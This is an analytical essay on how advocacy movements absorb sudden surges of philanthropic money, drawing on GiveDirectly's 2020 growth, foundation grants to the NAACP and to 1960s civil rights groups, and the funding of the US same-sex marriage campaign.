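# What happens to advocacy movements when philanthropic money suddenly surges

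## How a movement absorbs money, and how it can fail to

An advocacy movement is a loose collection of organisations, volunteers and donors who want to change laws, policies or public attitudes. Most movements rely on members' dues, small gifts and foundation grants, and this income usually changes slowly. Occasionally it multiplies, as it did for American civil rights groups in the 1960s, when large foundations took up their cause, and for bail funds in 2020, when strangers sent them money over a few weeks. By 2026 many charity leaders expected another surge, because forecasters thought fortunes made in artificial intelligence (AI) might add tens of billions of dollars a year to giving.

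A funding surge is a rise in a movement's income that is large relative to its previous budget and faster than its normal growth. How well the movement copes depends on its absorptive capacity, the amount of new money it can spend in a given time without its results per dollar falling sharply. Almost any cause gets a little less from its hundredth million dollars than from its first, so a small decline doesn't count as a failure.

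Aid agencies have worked with this idea for decades. Mark Aiken listed some of their methods in a reply to Morgan Fairless's *What if the third wave is a puddle?* (2026), a sceptical essay about the expected AI money. The agencies assess a group's capacity before scaling it up, and release money in stages as the group spends earlier instalments. Aiken complained that the people now planning for a surge hardly know of this experience.

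The best-known recent treatment is "The Absorption Problem", a 2026 essay by Nick Allardice. He runs GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, and earlier ran the petition site Change.org. Allardice distinguishes whether a cause can absorb money from whether more money will help, two questions that donors tend to merge. A museum endowment can take any sum, and so can political advertising, often with little effect. By contrast, the Against Malaria Foundation buys bednets, one of the best-evaluated purchases in charity, but spends only about $100–150 million a year because suitable places, seasons and supervised distributions are limited. Even so, when Dimagi, a software company, interviewed Allardice about the essay, he worried less about money going to the wrong place than about money going unspent because there were too few credible places to put it.

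### Inside one group

A group that receives a surge has to hire people, manage them and keep control of the cash. Allardice illustrates the management problem by counting possible working relationships. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* people, so growing from ten people to a hundred raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950. This is an upper limit, since a sensible office of a hundred splits into teams and most pairs never need to talk. But new staff do take up experienced colleagues' time, and Allardice's conclusion that fast hiring lowers a group's output before raising it seems right.

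Advocacy groups can build capacity if they have time. Strong and Kim (2012), in *Defining, Building, and Measuring Capacity*, evaluated a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation programme that funded consumer health coalitions in twelve states and gave them technical help for three years. The coalitions improved in five of the six capacities the programme targeted. Fundraising remained the weakest capacity for most of them, which is a problem because groups need it when a large grant ends.

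GiveDirectly's own surge came in 2020, with the pandemic. Allardice says the organization went from $40 million a year to about $250 million. The audited totals in GiveDirectly's *Financial Statements* (2021) are close to that, and its *Financial Statements* (2025) provide a comparison with a year well after the surge.

| GiveDirectly, $ million | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 44.6 | 229.4 | 130.2 |
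| Cash grants to recipients | 33.8 | 211.5 | 81.4 |
| Staff costs | 6.4 | 11.6 | 33.3 |

Most of the extra money GiveDirectly spent in 2020 went through a channel that another organisation had already built. GiveDirectly spent $147 million on COVID relief in the United States, but only about $250,000 of that on its own programme staff, because Propel, which makes an app for people on food stamps, already had a database of low-income families. The charity paid its first American recipients within ten days of first considering the idea, according to its *End of Year Update* (2020). Its spending on poverty abroad, where it has to find and enrol households itself, rose by 87 per cent, from $40.7 million to $76.2 million. GiveDirectly also had spare capacity, having told donors before the pandemic that it could handle more than $100 million a year (GiveDirectly, 2019).

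So the sixfold growth was real, but the charity's own field operation less than doubled. Allardice says the year still nearly broke the organisation. Many staff burned out, and managers took risks that succeeded partly by luck and that he would not take again. He doesn't say how many people left or describe any specific near miss, so readers have to take his word for how severe the strain was.

Later figures are harder to interpret. Staff costs rose from 14 per cent of GiveDirectly's spending in 2019 to 26 per cent in 2024, while the share that reached recipients as cash fell from 76 to 63 per cent. The apparent fall in results per dollar is partly a matter of timing, because GiveDirectly records grants when it commits to them, and in 2024 it also paid down some $45 million of earlier commitments. It had also started working in harder places.

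Charity evaluators have an older measure of how much more money a charity can absorb, called "room for more funding". GiveWell's *GiveDirectly* (2020) put the charity's room at several hundred million dollars beyond its expected income over the next three years. Commenting on Fairless's essay in August 2026, Allardice thought GiveDirectly could absorb about $1 billion in the next twelve months, more than seven times its 2024 spending. In the same discussion, Nick Laing doubted that it could realistically more than double each year.

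### Across the movement, and in politics

A movement can struggle to absorb money even when each of its groups is well run, because it may have too few good groups or too few people who know them well enough to judge a grant. Laing reported that donors had asked him three times in six months whether his organisation could take an extra $3–5 million at once. Fairless thinks animal welfare has this problem badly, with few organisations and little evidence about what would work at scale, so new money would have to go towards creating groups as well as funding existing ones.

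One answer is regranting, which means giving to an intermediary that chooses the final recipients. Fine and Jacobs, in *Building Capacity to Sustain Social Movements*, describe such a fund for parents and students organising over public schools. It raised close to $34 million from 76 funders over eight years and supported some 140 groups, which local consultants helped to vet. They advise offering training and other capacity help only to groups that are ready for it, since pressing it on reluctant ones is likely to backfire. The fund averaged about $4 million a year, and the same staff probably could not have placed $40 million in a year with the same care.

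Advocacy also faces a political limit that most charity work does not. Legislatures take up an issue when they choose to, courts need a suitable case, and in many years no amount of money will create an opening. Opponents also respond. Allardice, who has spent two decades on political and corporate campaigns, holds that ambitious spending often provokes organised opposition, pushes neutral people to take sides and helps the other side raise money. He bases this on experience and gives no cases or figures, but the mechanism is plausible.

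### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a field spends $100 million a year and can grow by at most 50 per cent a year before its results per dollar fall sharply. Donors suddenly offer it a total of $300 million a year.

| Year | On offer, $ million | Field can spend well | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 300 | 225 | 75 |
| 3 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

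The field reaches $300 million only in the third year, leaving $225 million unspent from the first two. The result depends heavily on the growth limit. At 25 per cent a year, the field doesn't reach $300 million until year five and leaves about $479 million unspent. If it can double each year, it gets there in year two and leaves $100 million unspent.

Now suppose the new money stops after year three. Spending drops from $300 million back to $100 million, and most of the jobs it paid for disappear. The 50 per cent limit on growth does not apply to cuts. If the groups had banked the $225 million, it would have covered the $200 million gap for a little over a year, giving them time to shrink in an orderly way. If the donors had pressed them to spend it at once, the groups would have got poor results and still faced the same drop.

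### The ways it goes wrong

A funding cliff is a sudden loss of income after a surge, which leaves a group with commitments it can no longer pay for. The danger rises with funder concentration, the share of a movement's income that comes from its largest one or few funders. Fairless adds that groups that hire for money that never arrives end up laying people off without having had a surge.

General operating support, meaning grants that a group may spend as it chooses, makes it easier to keep a reserve. It also makes it easier to fall into mission drift, spreading into new causes or activities until the group's original purpose suffers. Laing suggests being especially suspicious of organisations that propose brand-new activities just as donors become eager to give.

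Money also professionalises movements, shifting work from volunteers and members to paid staff, formal management and experts. McCarthy and Zald identified this trend early, in *The Trend of Social Movements in America* (1973). Professionalisation need not be a failure, since groups need someone to handle administration such as bookkeeping. It becomes one when members stop mattering and the group can mobilise only its employees.

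Channelling and capture are easy to confuse because both can leave a movement less radical than its activists wanted. In channelling, funders steer a movement towards moderate tactics by choosing which groups to fund, without changing any group's priorities. In capture, a group changes its own priorities to match its funder's.

The sociologist Edward Walker, in *Beyond Channeling and Professionalization*, reviews considerable evidence for channelling, in which foundations tend to fund moderate, professional groups, partly because only such groups can meet their reporting requirements. In the environmental movement, for instance, Robert Brulle and Craig Jenkins found that grants favoured causes such as preservation over environmental justice. Walker thinks scholars have relied too heavily on this account. He cites Tim Bartley's work on timber, where foundations backed schemes to certify well-managed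 forests rather than groups that might boycott timber companies. That is consistent with channelling, but the foundations also built a new field in which certification and disruptive protest sometimes helped each other.

The main reference on capture is *The Price of Civil Rights*, by the political scientist Megan Ming Francis. She argues that a small foundation redirected the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) from lynching to school segregation by tying the association's largest gift yet to education. On her account, funders have most influence over groups that are young and have few other funders, or whose finances are shaky. It seems to follow that a surge from many donors should protect a group, because it can then refuse any one of them, while a surge from a single donor may leave it richer but more exposed. Capture does get confused with channelling.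 The Rockefeller Archive Center applies Francis's phrase to the Ford Foundation, which gave its largest civil rights grants in the late 1960s to two moderate organisations. Choosing to fund moderates is channelling, unless the grants also changed those organisations' goals.

Backlash is organised opposition provoked by a movement's gains, its methods or the source of its money. The radical flank effect is the increase or decrease in support for a movement's moderates caused by its radicals. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate, and found that a radical flank raised support for the moderates. Attitudes in an online experiment may not carry over to votes or donations, but if they do, funders who withhold money from radicals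 may be weakening the moderates they prefer.

### What the law allows

In the United States, how a gift can be used depends largely on the legal form of the organisation the donor chooses. A 501(c)(3) organisation, the ordinary charity, can take tax-deductible gifts, but it may not campaign in elections and may lobby only a little. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and may campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). Gifts to it are not deductible. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

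The limit on lobbying by charities most restricts those that grow. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out a sliding scale that most charities can choose. A charity may spend 20 per cent of its first $500,000 on lobbying, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of everything above $1.5 million, up to a total of $1 million. It reaches that ceiling when it spends $17 million a year. If a surge then takes its spending to $170 million, its lobbying allowance stays at $1 million and falls from about 6 per cent of its budget to 0.6 per cent. No more than a quarter of the allowance may go on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators, and a charity that overspends owes a 25 per cent tax on the excess (Political Law Briefing, 2026).

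Tax deductions therefore steer more of a surge towards research, education and lawsuits, even when the opportunity is a bill in Congress. Donors can also take the deduction when they pay into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity, and recommend grants from it later, perhaps years later, so a surge of giving into these accounts may not bring a surge of money to any movement.

### Whether the money was to blame

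A surge in funding does not always cause the problems that come after it. Judging whether it did requires knowing whether the problem began after the money arrived, whether it also appeared where funding did not surge, and what else happened at the time.

In 2022 some GiveDirectly staff in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo kept SIM cards that they had registered in poor families' names and collected the payments. GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023) puts the loss at just under $1.2 million, or 0.8 per cent of what the charity delivered worldwide that year. The fraud came two years after the surge in money, when the charity was still delivering about four times as much as in 2019. But fraud is also common in aid groups that have had no surge. GiveDirectly quotes a former head of counter-fraud at Oxfam GB, who put typical losses at 2 to 5 per cent of income. GiveDirectly blames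 an exception that managers made because of militia violence, which let staff register the cards themselves so that recipients didn't have to make a dangerous journey to an independent agent. A slower-growing charity might have examined that exception more carefully, though nobody can check that now, but the evidence gives little reason to blame the surge.

The effect of money is usually harder to isolate in advocacy cases, because surges in giving tend to follow events that put a movement in the news, such as a killing, a court ruling or an election. The same events also bring in new members, alarm opponents and change what politicians will risk. The most useful comparison is often with groups in the same movement that went through the same months but received little of the money.

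## Foundation money and the American civil rights movement

Francis based her account of movement capture on a single grant, which a small left-wing foundation promised to the NAACP in 1930. The foundation was formally named the American Fund for Public Service, but most people called it the Garland Fund. In 1920 Charles Garland, a Harvard undergraduate who thought private property was the main cause of unrest, refused an inheritance of about $1 million. Roger Baldwin, who had founded the American Civil Liberties Union earlier that year, persuaded him to accept it and give it to a board that would spend it on labour unions, minorities and radical education. The board began work in 1922, and the rising stock market of the 1920s nearly doubled its funds.

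That was still small for a foundation. Andrew Carnegie and his estate had given away some $350 million by the early 1920s (John Fabian Witt, *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, 2022). But the NAACP relied mainly on its members' money, and before the fund's first gift it had never received $1,000 or more from a foundation or a rich individual.

### The grant that turned to schools

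The NAACP's main work in those years was its campaign against lynching. The fund's first gifts, $2,500 in October 1922 and $865.50 the following January, paid for publicity for a federal anti-lynching bill, which passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate. A few weeks later, in *Moore v. Dempsey* (1923), the NAACP persuaded the Supreme Court that a trial dominated by a mob is not fair. Garland had told his board not to use grants to control anyone's policy, and at first the board only chose among the applications it received.

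In May 1929 the directors agreed to consider only projects that they or their committees had sponsored, after Morris Ernst, a lawyer and the fund's treasurer, complained that the fund was spending its dwindling assets without a clear purpose. The civil rights committee consisted of Ernst, the magazine editor Lewis Gannett, and James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the fund's only Black director. The committee's plan for the NAACP shrank repeatedly over the next five years.

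| Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 1929 | $294,000–314,000 proposed | Equal rights in schools, voting, railways and juries, with $10,000 for work on lynching |
| 1930 | $100,000 approved, by six votes to five | Lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and residential segregation |
| 1933 | $20,000 proposed, $10,000 approved | Schools and interstate transport |
| 1934 | The same $10,000 | Schools only |

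Most of the shrinkage after 1930 was due to the Depression, which wiped out much of the fund's portfolio. According to Witt, the NAACP's lawsuits finally received barely $30,000. Charles Hamilton Houston, who joined the NAACP as its full-time lawyer in 1934, decided that $10,000 could not support national campaigns on two subjects and chose schools. The lawsuits that followed led, twenty years later, to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court ruling against school segregation.

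Francis relies heavily on letters from March 1930, when Ernst and Walter White, who was taking over from Johnson at the NAACP, had to cut the plan to $100,000. Ernst complained that White's slowness was damaging their case. Johnson advised White that Ernst probably wanted "the legalistic ones" among the possible plans, "but you ought to make ours." White then told Ernst "I will give you what you want" if Ernst would explain what that was. He sent the draft with a note that he had no pride of authorship. Francis reads the delay as quiet resistance and concludes that Ernst was the real source of the education plan.

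The letters show that Ernst shaped the plan and that White resented it, but they are weaker evidence about schools. None of the passages Francis quotes from that month mentions schools or lynching, and part of White's complaint was that he had already sent the costs. Francis has better evidence in the five recommendations that Johnson gave the fund in 1924, which put the anti-lynching campaign first and equal school funding last. She also coded the minutes of the NAACP's board from 1911 to 1940 and found that racial violence was the leading subject every year until 1931, after which education rose sharply. The timing fits her argument, but any board will spend its meetings on the work it has money for, so the minutes can't show what the NAACP would have chosen with an unrestricted grant.

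Witt replies that the NAACP's leaders had their own reasons for the schools campaign. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the association's magazine, applied to the fund in 1924 for money to study unequal school spending in the South, five years before the fund began designing its own projects. Johnson argued the same year that better schools would bring Black workers into the labour movement. A decade of paying for strikes and union drives had produced very little, partly because white unions excluded Black workers. On this view, the schools campaign was a way to build the power of Black labour. It was also attractive because a court victory could redirect more state tax money to Black children than any foundation could give.

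The NAACP had a practical reason for attacking segregation itself, a choice later critics thought naive. Nathan Margold, a lawyer it hired with the grant, reported in 1931 that suits for equal funding would require separate trials in hundreds of school districts, and that each district could return to unequal funding after losing. If districts could not separate the races, it would be harder for them to spend more on white children.

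Some of Witt's evidence has the same weakness as Francis's. Johnson and White were writing to or about a funder whose left-wing directors complained that the NAACP had no labour programme, so they had good reason to describe schools as a labour issue. Francis answers the claim that Du Bois was behind the campaign by pointing out that the 1930 grant left out his magazine, to his annoyance, and that he was by then losing faith in education as the route to equality. She also objects to treating the NAACP's choice as ordinary strategy, because a poor Black organisation facing a mostly white board could not bargain as an equal. A joint committee of three members from the fund and two from the NAACP, including Johnson, supervised the grant.

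Witt once suggested that the NAACP had co-opted the fund, but his view has shifted somewhat. In 2025 he published a full history, *The Radical Fund*, and a two-part guide to its arguments. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, Witt (2025) describes the relationship as "neither capture nor cooptation, but instead mutual remaking." Black groups learned organising methods from the unions that the fund supported, and the unions learned how much white racism stood in their way. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, Witt (2025) treats the lawsuits as a central part of the movement's labour strategy, disagreeing with historians who see them as a rival to it.

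The 6–5 vote makes it hard to treat the fund as having a single agenda. Communist directors and their allies, Baldwin among them, opposed the grant because they wanted to fund groups that favoured self-determination for Black southerners. Garland thought the NAACP was not radical enough. Ernst, Gannett and Johnson pushed the plan through, and Johnson belonged to both the fund and the NAACP. Witt counts the NAACP campaign among the insiders' projects that received a growing share of the fund's later grants.

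On balance, Francis seems right that the promise of money changed what the NAACP worked on, and that its leaders had less say than the older histories assumed. She hasn't shown that they would otherwise have kept their focus on lynching. They never dropped the issue, as she acknowledges, and kept pressing Congress for an anti-lynching law. The 1930 plan also included jury discrimination, which was close to the issue in *Moore*, and which was dropped because of the crash. Even a small amount of money had this effect. The NAACP reorganised its legal work around a pledge of $100,000 and received less than a third of it.

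### The money of the 1960s

By the 1960s there were many more funders and several competing groups. In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines published a study of the main civil rights organisations' income between 1957 and 1970, as some of them became more militant. Many people believed that the militants had hurt the whole movement by frightening off white supporters. Haines tested this by tracking exogenous income, his term for money from outside the movement, including from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government. If the militants were doing harm, the moderates' outside income should have fallen.

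He later expanded the work into a book, which Mary Nell Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, reviewed. It covers seven groups, which Haines ranked from moderate to radical:

1. the National Urban League
2. the NAACP
3. the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a separate organisation of lawyers
4. the Southern Regional Council
5. the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), Martin Luther King's organisation
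6. the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE)
7. the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC)

The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total rose dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965 the income of CORE and SNCC generally fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' income, a positive radical flank effect. He added that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and that both acts met long-standing demands of the moderate groups.

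The figures are less solid than the conclusion. Morgan found that 46 per cent of the outside income in the book was estimated or missing. Haines also credited the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers with making the moderates look acceptable, but included neither in his income data. The Urban League dominates the total. When the sociologist Pamela Oliver charted Haines's numbers in her lecture slides, *Organizational Issues* (2014), the scale had to run to $16 million with the League included, but only to $3.5 million without it. The League ran job training and housing programmes, and Haines counted government money, so part of its growth may have been payment for services that officials would have wanted anyway.

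The moderates' income could also have risen because marches, police violence and new laws made civil rights the leading domestic issue of the decade, whether or not donors were worried about the radicals. Knowing what the donors were thinking helps separate these explanations, and records survive for the Ford Foundation, then the richest in the world.

The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Big Philanthropy and Social Justice* reports that grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 to 40 per cent of the Ford Foundation's domestic programme spending between 1965 and 1970. In 1965 Christopher Edley, Ford's first Black programme officer, surveyed the field and judged that none of SCLC, CORE and SNCC could lead the movement. He presented Ford as an influence that might "reduce the dominant role of the man in the street." After the riots of 1967, uneasy staff tried to strengthen the movement's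 moderates. This is close to the motive that Haines's theory requires, and it makes his explanation more believable for foundations than the income figures alone do. It doesn't settle how much of the increase came from fear of radicals, because Ford had other reasons to give more. McGeorge Bundy, who became president in 1966, was far keener on civil rights than his predecessor, and Edley had argued that the foundation should help put the new Civil Rights Act into practice.

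The League got by far the most from Ford. In 1966 Ford gave it $600,000 for a headquarters and $1.5 million for housing projects, and by 1970 was giving it just over $4 million a year. The Legal Defense Fund received $1 million in 1966 for a legal aid programme for the poor and $1.15 million in 1969 for general support. SNCC received nothing from Ford.

### Channelling, and whether the protests would have faded anyway

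In 1986, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert examined how this foundation money had affected the movement. They compared funding records with counts of protests and other movement events taken from newspapers. According to one theory they tested, associated with McCarthy and Zald, outside money and professional organisers had largely created the protests of the 1960s. According to another, wealthy patrons had used money to tame the movement.

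The order of events counts against the first theory. According to Oliver's summary of the study, protest came before the outside money, so foundations were reacting to a movement that already existed. As the 1960s went on, they gave a growing share of the money to moderate groups. Funding fell after 1973, when disruption had died down.

Jenkins and Eckert described the effect of the grants as channelling: the money built up the moderate, professional part of the movement, which then had more staff and was better able to last than the rest. They found little sign of cooptation, in which patrons buy off militants so that they give up their aims. The grants did not seem to distract activists from the more militant Black Power agenda, and some went to groups that the funders knew to be militant, apparently to support them.

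Ford's files complicate this a little. A 1967 staff paper proposed to help CORE and SCLC in "fashioning rational, goal-oriented programs of constructive action", which shows an intention to coopt them. Ford made little progress. It paid for a leadership conference for 150 of SCLC's ministers in Miami in 1968, and sent an officer who reported poor planning and too much rhetoric, and who asked King and his colleagues about the march on Washington they were preparing. SCLC never got another programme grant. CORE also received one grant. Robert Allen argued in 1969 that Ford's money had moved CORE from Black Power to Black capitalism, which would be full capture, and Francis cites his book as a forerunner of her own argument. One grant seems a weak explanation for so large a change, though CORE was short of money by then and may have been easier to influence.

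The main objection to blaming the foundations for the end of mass protest is that it would have ended anyway. The timing supports this, since protest had already spread before the big grants came, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 had met the demands that united the southern campaigns. After that, the groups disagreed about what to ask for next. SNCC, which had no Ford money to moderate it, still fell apart by the early 1970s.

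SNCC's collapse doesn't rule out channelling by funders, however, because the loss of outside donations after 1965 was part of its trouble. A better test would be whether protests lasted longer in a militant group that kept its income, but none of the seven groups is a clean example. The sociologists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in 1977 that organisation itself tames poor people's movements, whoever pays for it. Oliver reads the long debate that followed as showing that the taming is real but that organisations help movements win in some cases.

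Most likely, street protest would have declined under any pattern of funding, and the foundations mainly affected which organisations survived. The survivors were groups of lawyers and service professionals, who could defend the new laws in court but were much less able to organise large protests.

### Cleveland and the Tax Reform Act

In 1967 Ford made its one grant to CORE, $475,000 for the Cleveland chapter. The grant caused far more trouble than the millions Ford gave the Urban League. Part of it paid for a voter registration drive in the city's Black neighbourhoods. The *New York Times* put the grant on its front page that July and noted that the drive might help Carl Stokes, a Black candidate for mayor. Stokes won in November and became the first Black mayor of a major American city. Ford's critics said its money had swung the election.

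The drive was much smaller than the Voter Education Project, a years-long registration effort across the South funded largely by the Taconic and Field foundations. Cleveland was different because one foundation had paid one militant group to register voters in one city shortly before a close, racially divided election. CORE had also just dropped the word "multiracial" from its mission, which alarmed white liberals. Bundy later said that CORE had been responsible and careful, but not sophisticated enough to foresee the political effect. That seems a little unfair, since Ford had approved the drive.

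The backlash began before Cleveland. When Bundy announced in August 1966 that the Ford Foundation would take up civil rights, segregationists threatened to boycott Ford cars and angry dealers complained, although the carmaker and the foundation were separate bodies. Congress had already investigated foundations twice in the 1950s, and Representative Wright Patman had been looking into tax-exempt organisations since 1961. Richard Nixon encouraged scrutiny of liberal foundations when he took office in January 1969, and hearings opened within a month. When Bundy testified, members questioned him closely about the CORE grant, one of nineteen on which his staff had prepared notes because they had caused some controversy.

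The Tax Reform Act became law that December. It created a separate legal class of private foundations, with stricter rules than other charities face. Many of them had little to do with civil rights. Foundations had to pay a tax on their investment income and give away a minimum amount each year, and they could not make deals with their own donors and managers. Other provisions bore directly on movements, through a penalty tax on certain kinds of spending:

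- **Lobbying.** A foundation may not pay for efforts to influence legislation or earmark a grant for them, though it may give general support to a charity that does some lobbying of its own.
- **Elections.** It may not try to influence the outcome of a particular election.
- **Voter registration.** It may fund a drive only through a nonpartisan group that works in at least five states and over more than one election period. The group may take no more than a quarter of its support from any one tax-exempt organisation, and the foundation may not restrict its gift to a particular state.

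A grant like Ford's in Cleveland fails the five-state test. A regional effort such as the Voter Education Project could still qualify, but it could no longer depend on one or two large foundations. The registration rule looks like a direct response to the Cleveland grant, though Congress would probably have regulated foundations in some form without that grant, given how long Patman had been investigating them.

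The Act did not restrict lawsuits, and Ford was already moving towards them. By 1970 its staff had concluded that trying to moderate militant groups wasn't worth the trouble, and they turned to civil rights litigation and public interest law, which means suing on behalf of large groups who could not otherwise afford it. By 1976 Ford had spent nearly $31 million on organisations doing this work, including the Mexican American Legal Defense and Education Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. The appeal, according to an internal evaluation that year, was that a test case could affect many people for less than it cost to build housing.

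Witt and the law professor David Pozen disagree about how far tax law is responsible for this preference. Pozen thinks that the changes since 1969 push foundations towards litigation by giving it clearer tax benefits than other strategies. Witt doubts this, because if a movement needs both lawsuits and organising, making lawsuits cheaper frees money for more of both. He accepts that the tax rules could help one side where activists already disagree about tactics, as they did in the civil rights movement by the late 1960s. But Ford began building public interest law firms in 1967, two years before the Act, so the law can only have strengthened a preference that Ford already had.

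## The campaign for same-sex marriage in the United States

On 26 June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. Public support for same-sex marriage had risen from 27 per cent in a 1996 Gallup poll to around 60 per cent in 2015 polls. Foundations paid for much of the campaign in between. They helped the movement write a plan in 2005, when they were still giving modest sums, and gave more as the plan progressed. The Ford Foundation, by contrast, made its large civil rights grants in the 1960s after the protests had already spread.

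Foundations supporting the campaign worked through the Civil Marriage Collaborative, which began with 11 members in 2004 and grew to 14. Together they gave $153 million over eleven years, about $14 million a year. They pooled only a little over $20 million of it and gave the rest as separate grants.

Other totals are hard to reconcile with this one. In *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality*, the historian Benjamin Soskis (2018) cites an estimate of $120 million from all private donors, but also says that the Gill Foundation, a member of the Collaborative, gave more than $300 million to the campaign alone. The larger figure probably includes Gill's giving to gay rights in general.

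### A cause that few funders wanted

In 1990, three same-sex couples in Hawaii wanted to sue for the right to marry, but the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Lambda Legal, the main gay-rights law group, turned them down. The couples raised money from small local donors, and their lawyer charged half his usual rate. In 1993 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the state's ban on same-sex marriage was presumptively unconstitutional. In response, Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act in 1996, which denied same-sex marriages federal recognition, and by 2000 thirty states had passed laws against recognising them.

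Evan Wolfson, a lawyer at Lambda who had argued for same-sex marriage since his law school thesis in 1983, concluded that the cause needed its own organisation. The Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund, a San Francisco foundation, offered him $10 million over four or five years if he could raise the same amount elsewhere. He couldn't, because other foundations thought marriage too risky, so Haas gave $2.5 million instead. Soskis marks some of these figures as unconfirmed. Wolfson's group, Freedom to Marry, opened in 2003 and operated on $1.2–1.5 million a year until 2009.

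Massachusetts became the first state to allow same-sex marriage in May 2004, after a court ruling the previous autumn. Voters in thirteen states passed constitutional bans that year. In the eleven states that voted in November, the bans won about 70 per cent of the vote on average, and some leading gay-rights groups wanted to retreat from the issue.

Early in 2005 the Haas Fund and the Gill Foundation, founded by the software entrepreneur Tim Gill, brought 26 movement leaders together in Denver. A member of Gill's staff shut the doors and told them that nobody would leave until they had a plan. Matt Coles of the ACLU did most of the drafting over the following months, and every major group signed the final paper. Under the plan, the movement would try to win marriage in ten states, civil unions in ten more and weaker protections in another ten, and raise public support in the remaining twenty,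 before asking the Supreme Court or Congress to settle the matter nationally.

This looks a little like capture, since some of those groups would have given marriage a lower priority if left alone. Bridgespan's *Marriage Equality*, a friendly case study by a consulting firm, states that funders brought the leaders together to narrow their goal from equal protection in general to marriage. But the plan's content came from lawyers and activists, above all Wolfson, who had been pushing the same state-by-state idea since 2001. Accounts also differ on whether the funders or the activists first wanted a common strategy. It is probably fairest to say that the funders took one side in an existing argument within the movement, and that their side then won.

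### How the money followed the plan

The Collaborative started by spreading small sums widely. Its first 19 grants came to $935,000 and went to 17 organisations in ten states. After ballot defeats in California in 2008 and Maine in 2009, it halved the number of states it funded and made fewer, larger grants. To get any money, state groups now had to submit polling that showed enough support to build on and a worked-out plan for public education.

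The Collaborative's members met movement leaders, pollsters and grantees every year, and visited grantees together. Paul Di Donato, who directed the Collaborative from 2007, says in Candid's *Funding the Marriage Equality Movement* that other donors treated its approval as a sign of quality, and he estimates that it influenced a further $10–15 million. Sharing information and judgments in this way is one way to address the shortage of people who know groups well enough to judge a grant, but a few funders relying on the same information can also make the same mistake.

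Freedom to Marry was the main beneficiary. In 2009 Wolfson proposed turning it from a strategy centre into a national campaign, and its income rose quickly.

| Year | Freedom to Marry's revenue, $ million |
|---|---|
| 2003–2009 | 1.2–1.5 a year |
| 2010 | 2.5 |
| 2011 | 4.9 |
| 2012 | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 12.2 |

The organisation's revenue nearly doubled in 2011 and rose by almost three-quarters in 2012. Its staff grew from five to between 30 and 40. Nobody describes strain like GiveDirectly's in 2020, but nearly everyone who has written about the organisation's inner workings belonged to it or funded it. It had some advantages, since its strategy was already settled, it hired people who had run the defence of marriage in Massachusetts, and it passed part of the money on to state groups.

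Freedom to Marry also came to depend less on any one funder. The grants listed in Haas Jr. Fund's *Freedom to Marry* add up to $375,000 in 2014, about 3 per cent of the organisation's revenue that year. Much of the growth came from individual donors, many of them gay or with gay children. The hedge fund manager Paul Singer, a Republican with a gay son, had given $1.7 million by August 2012 (The Advocate, 2012).

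### Education money and election money

The Collaborative's pooled fund paid only for 501(c)(3) work, which in practice meant changing public opinion with very little lobbying. Its grants paid for opinion research, door-to-door canvassing, work with churches and advertising about gay families, but could not pay for advertisements asking people to vote for a ballot measure. As an election approached, its grantees wound down this work, and separate campaigns funded by 501(c)(4) and other non-foundation money took over.

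In Maine, advocates used only charitable money from 2010 until early 2012, while they tested messages and talked to voters. They switched to political money for the ballot campaign, after much of the persuading was done. Freedom to Marry raised both kinds of money within one organisation, with about 80 per cent of its income for education and 20 per cent for politics.

Rich individuals paid for most of the rest. Gill set up the Gill Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), which in 2006 helped defeat 50 of the 70 candidates it opposed, in a year when Democrats did well anyway. He spent $1 million to help Democrats take the New York Senate in 2008. When several Democrats voted against a marriage bill the next year, the fund targeted legislators who had opposed the bill, and a marriage bill passed in 2011. In 2012 Amazon founder Jeff Bezos gave $2.5 million to the ballot campaign in Washington state. Opponents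 of a same-sex marriage ban in Minnesota had raised $8.2 million by late September, according to MPR News' *Opponents of same-sex marriage ban reports raising $8.2 million* (2012).

The separation kept the foundations within the law, but it makes the $153 million a poor measure of what the victory cost, because that figure leaves out most of the election money.

### Proposition 8

California's Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on same-sex marriage in May 2008, and thousands of couples married over the next few months. Opponents put Proposition 8 on the November ballot to add a ban to the state constitution. Early polls showed the measure losing. The No on 8 campaign underestimated how hard Catholic and Mormon churches would work to pass it.

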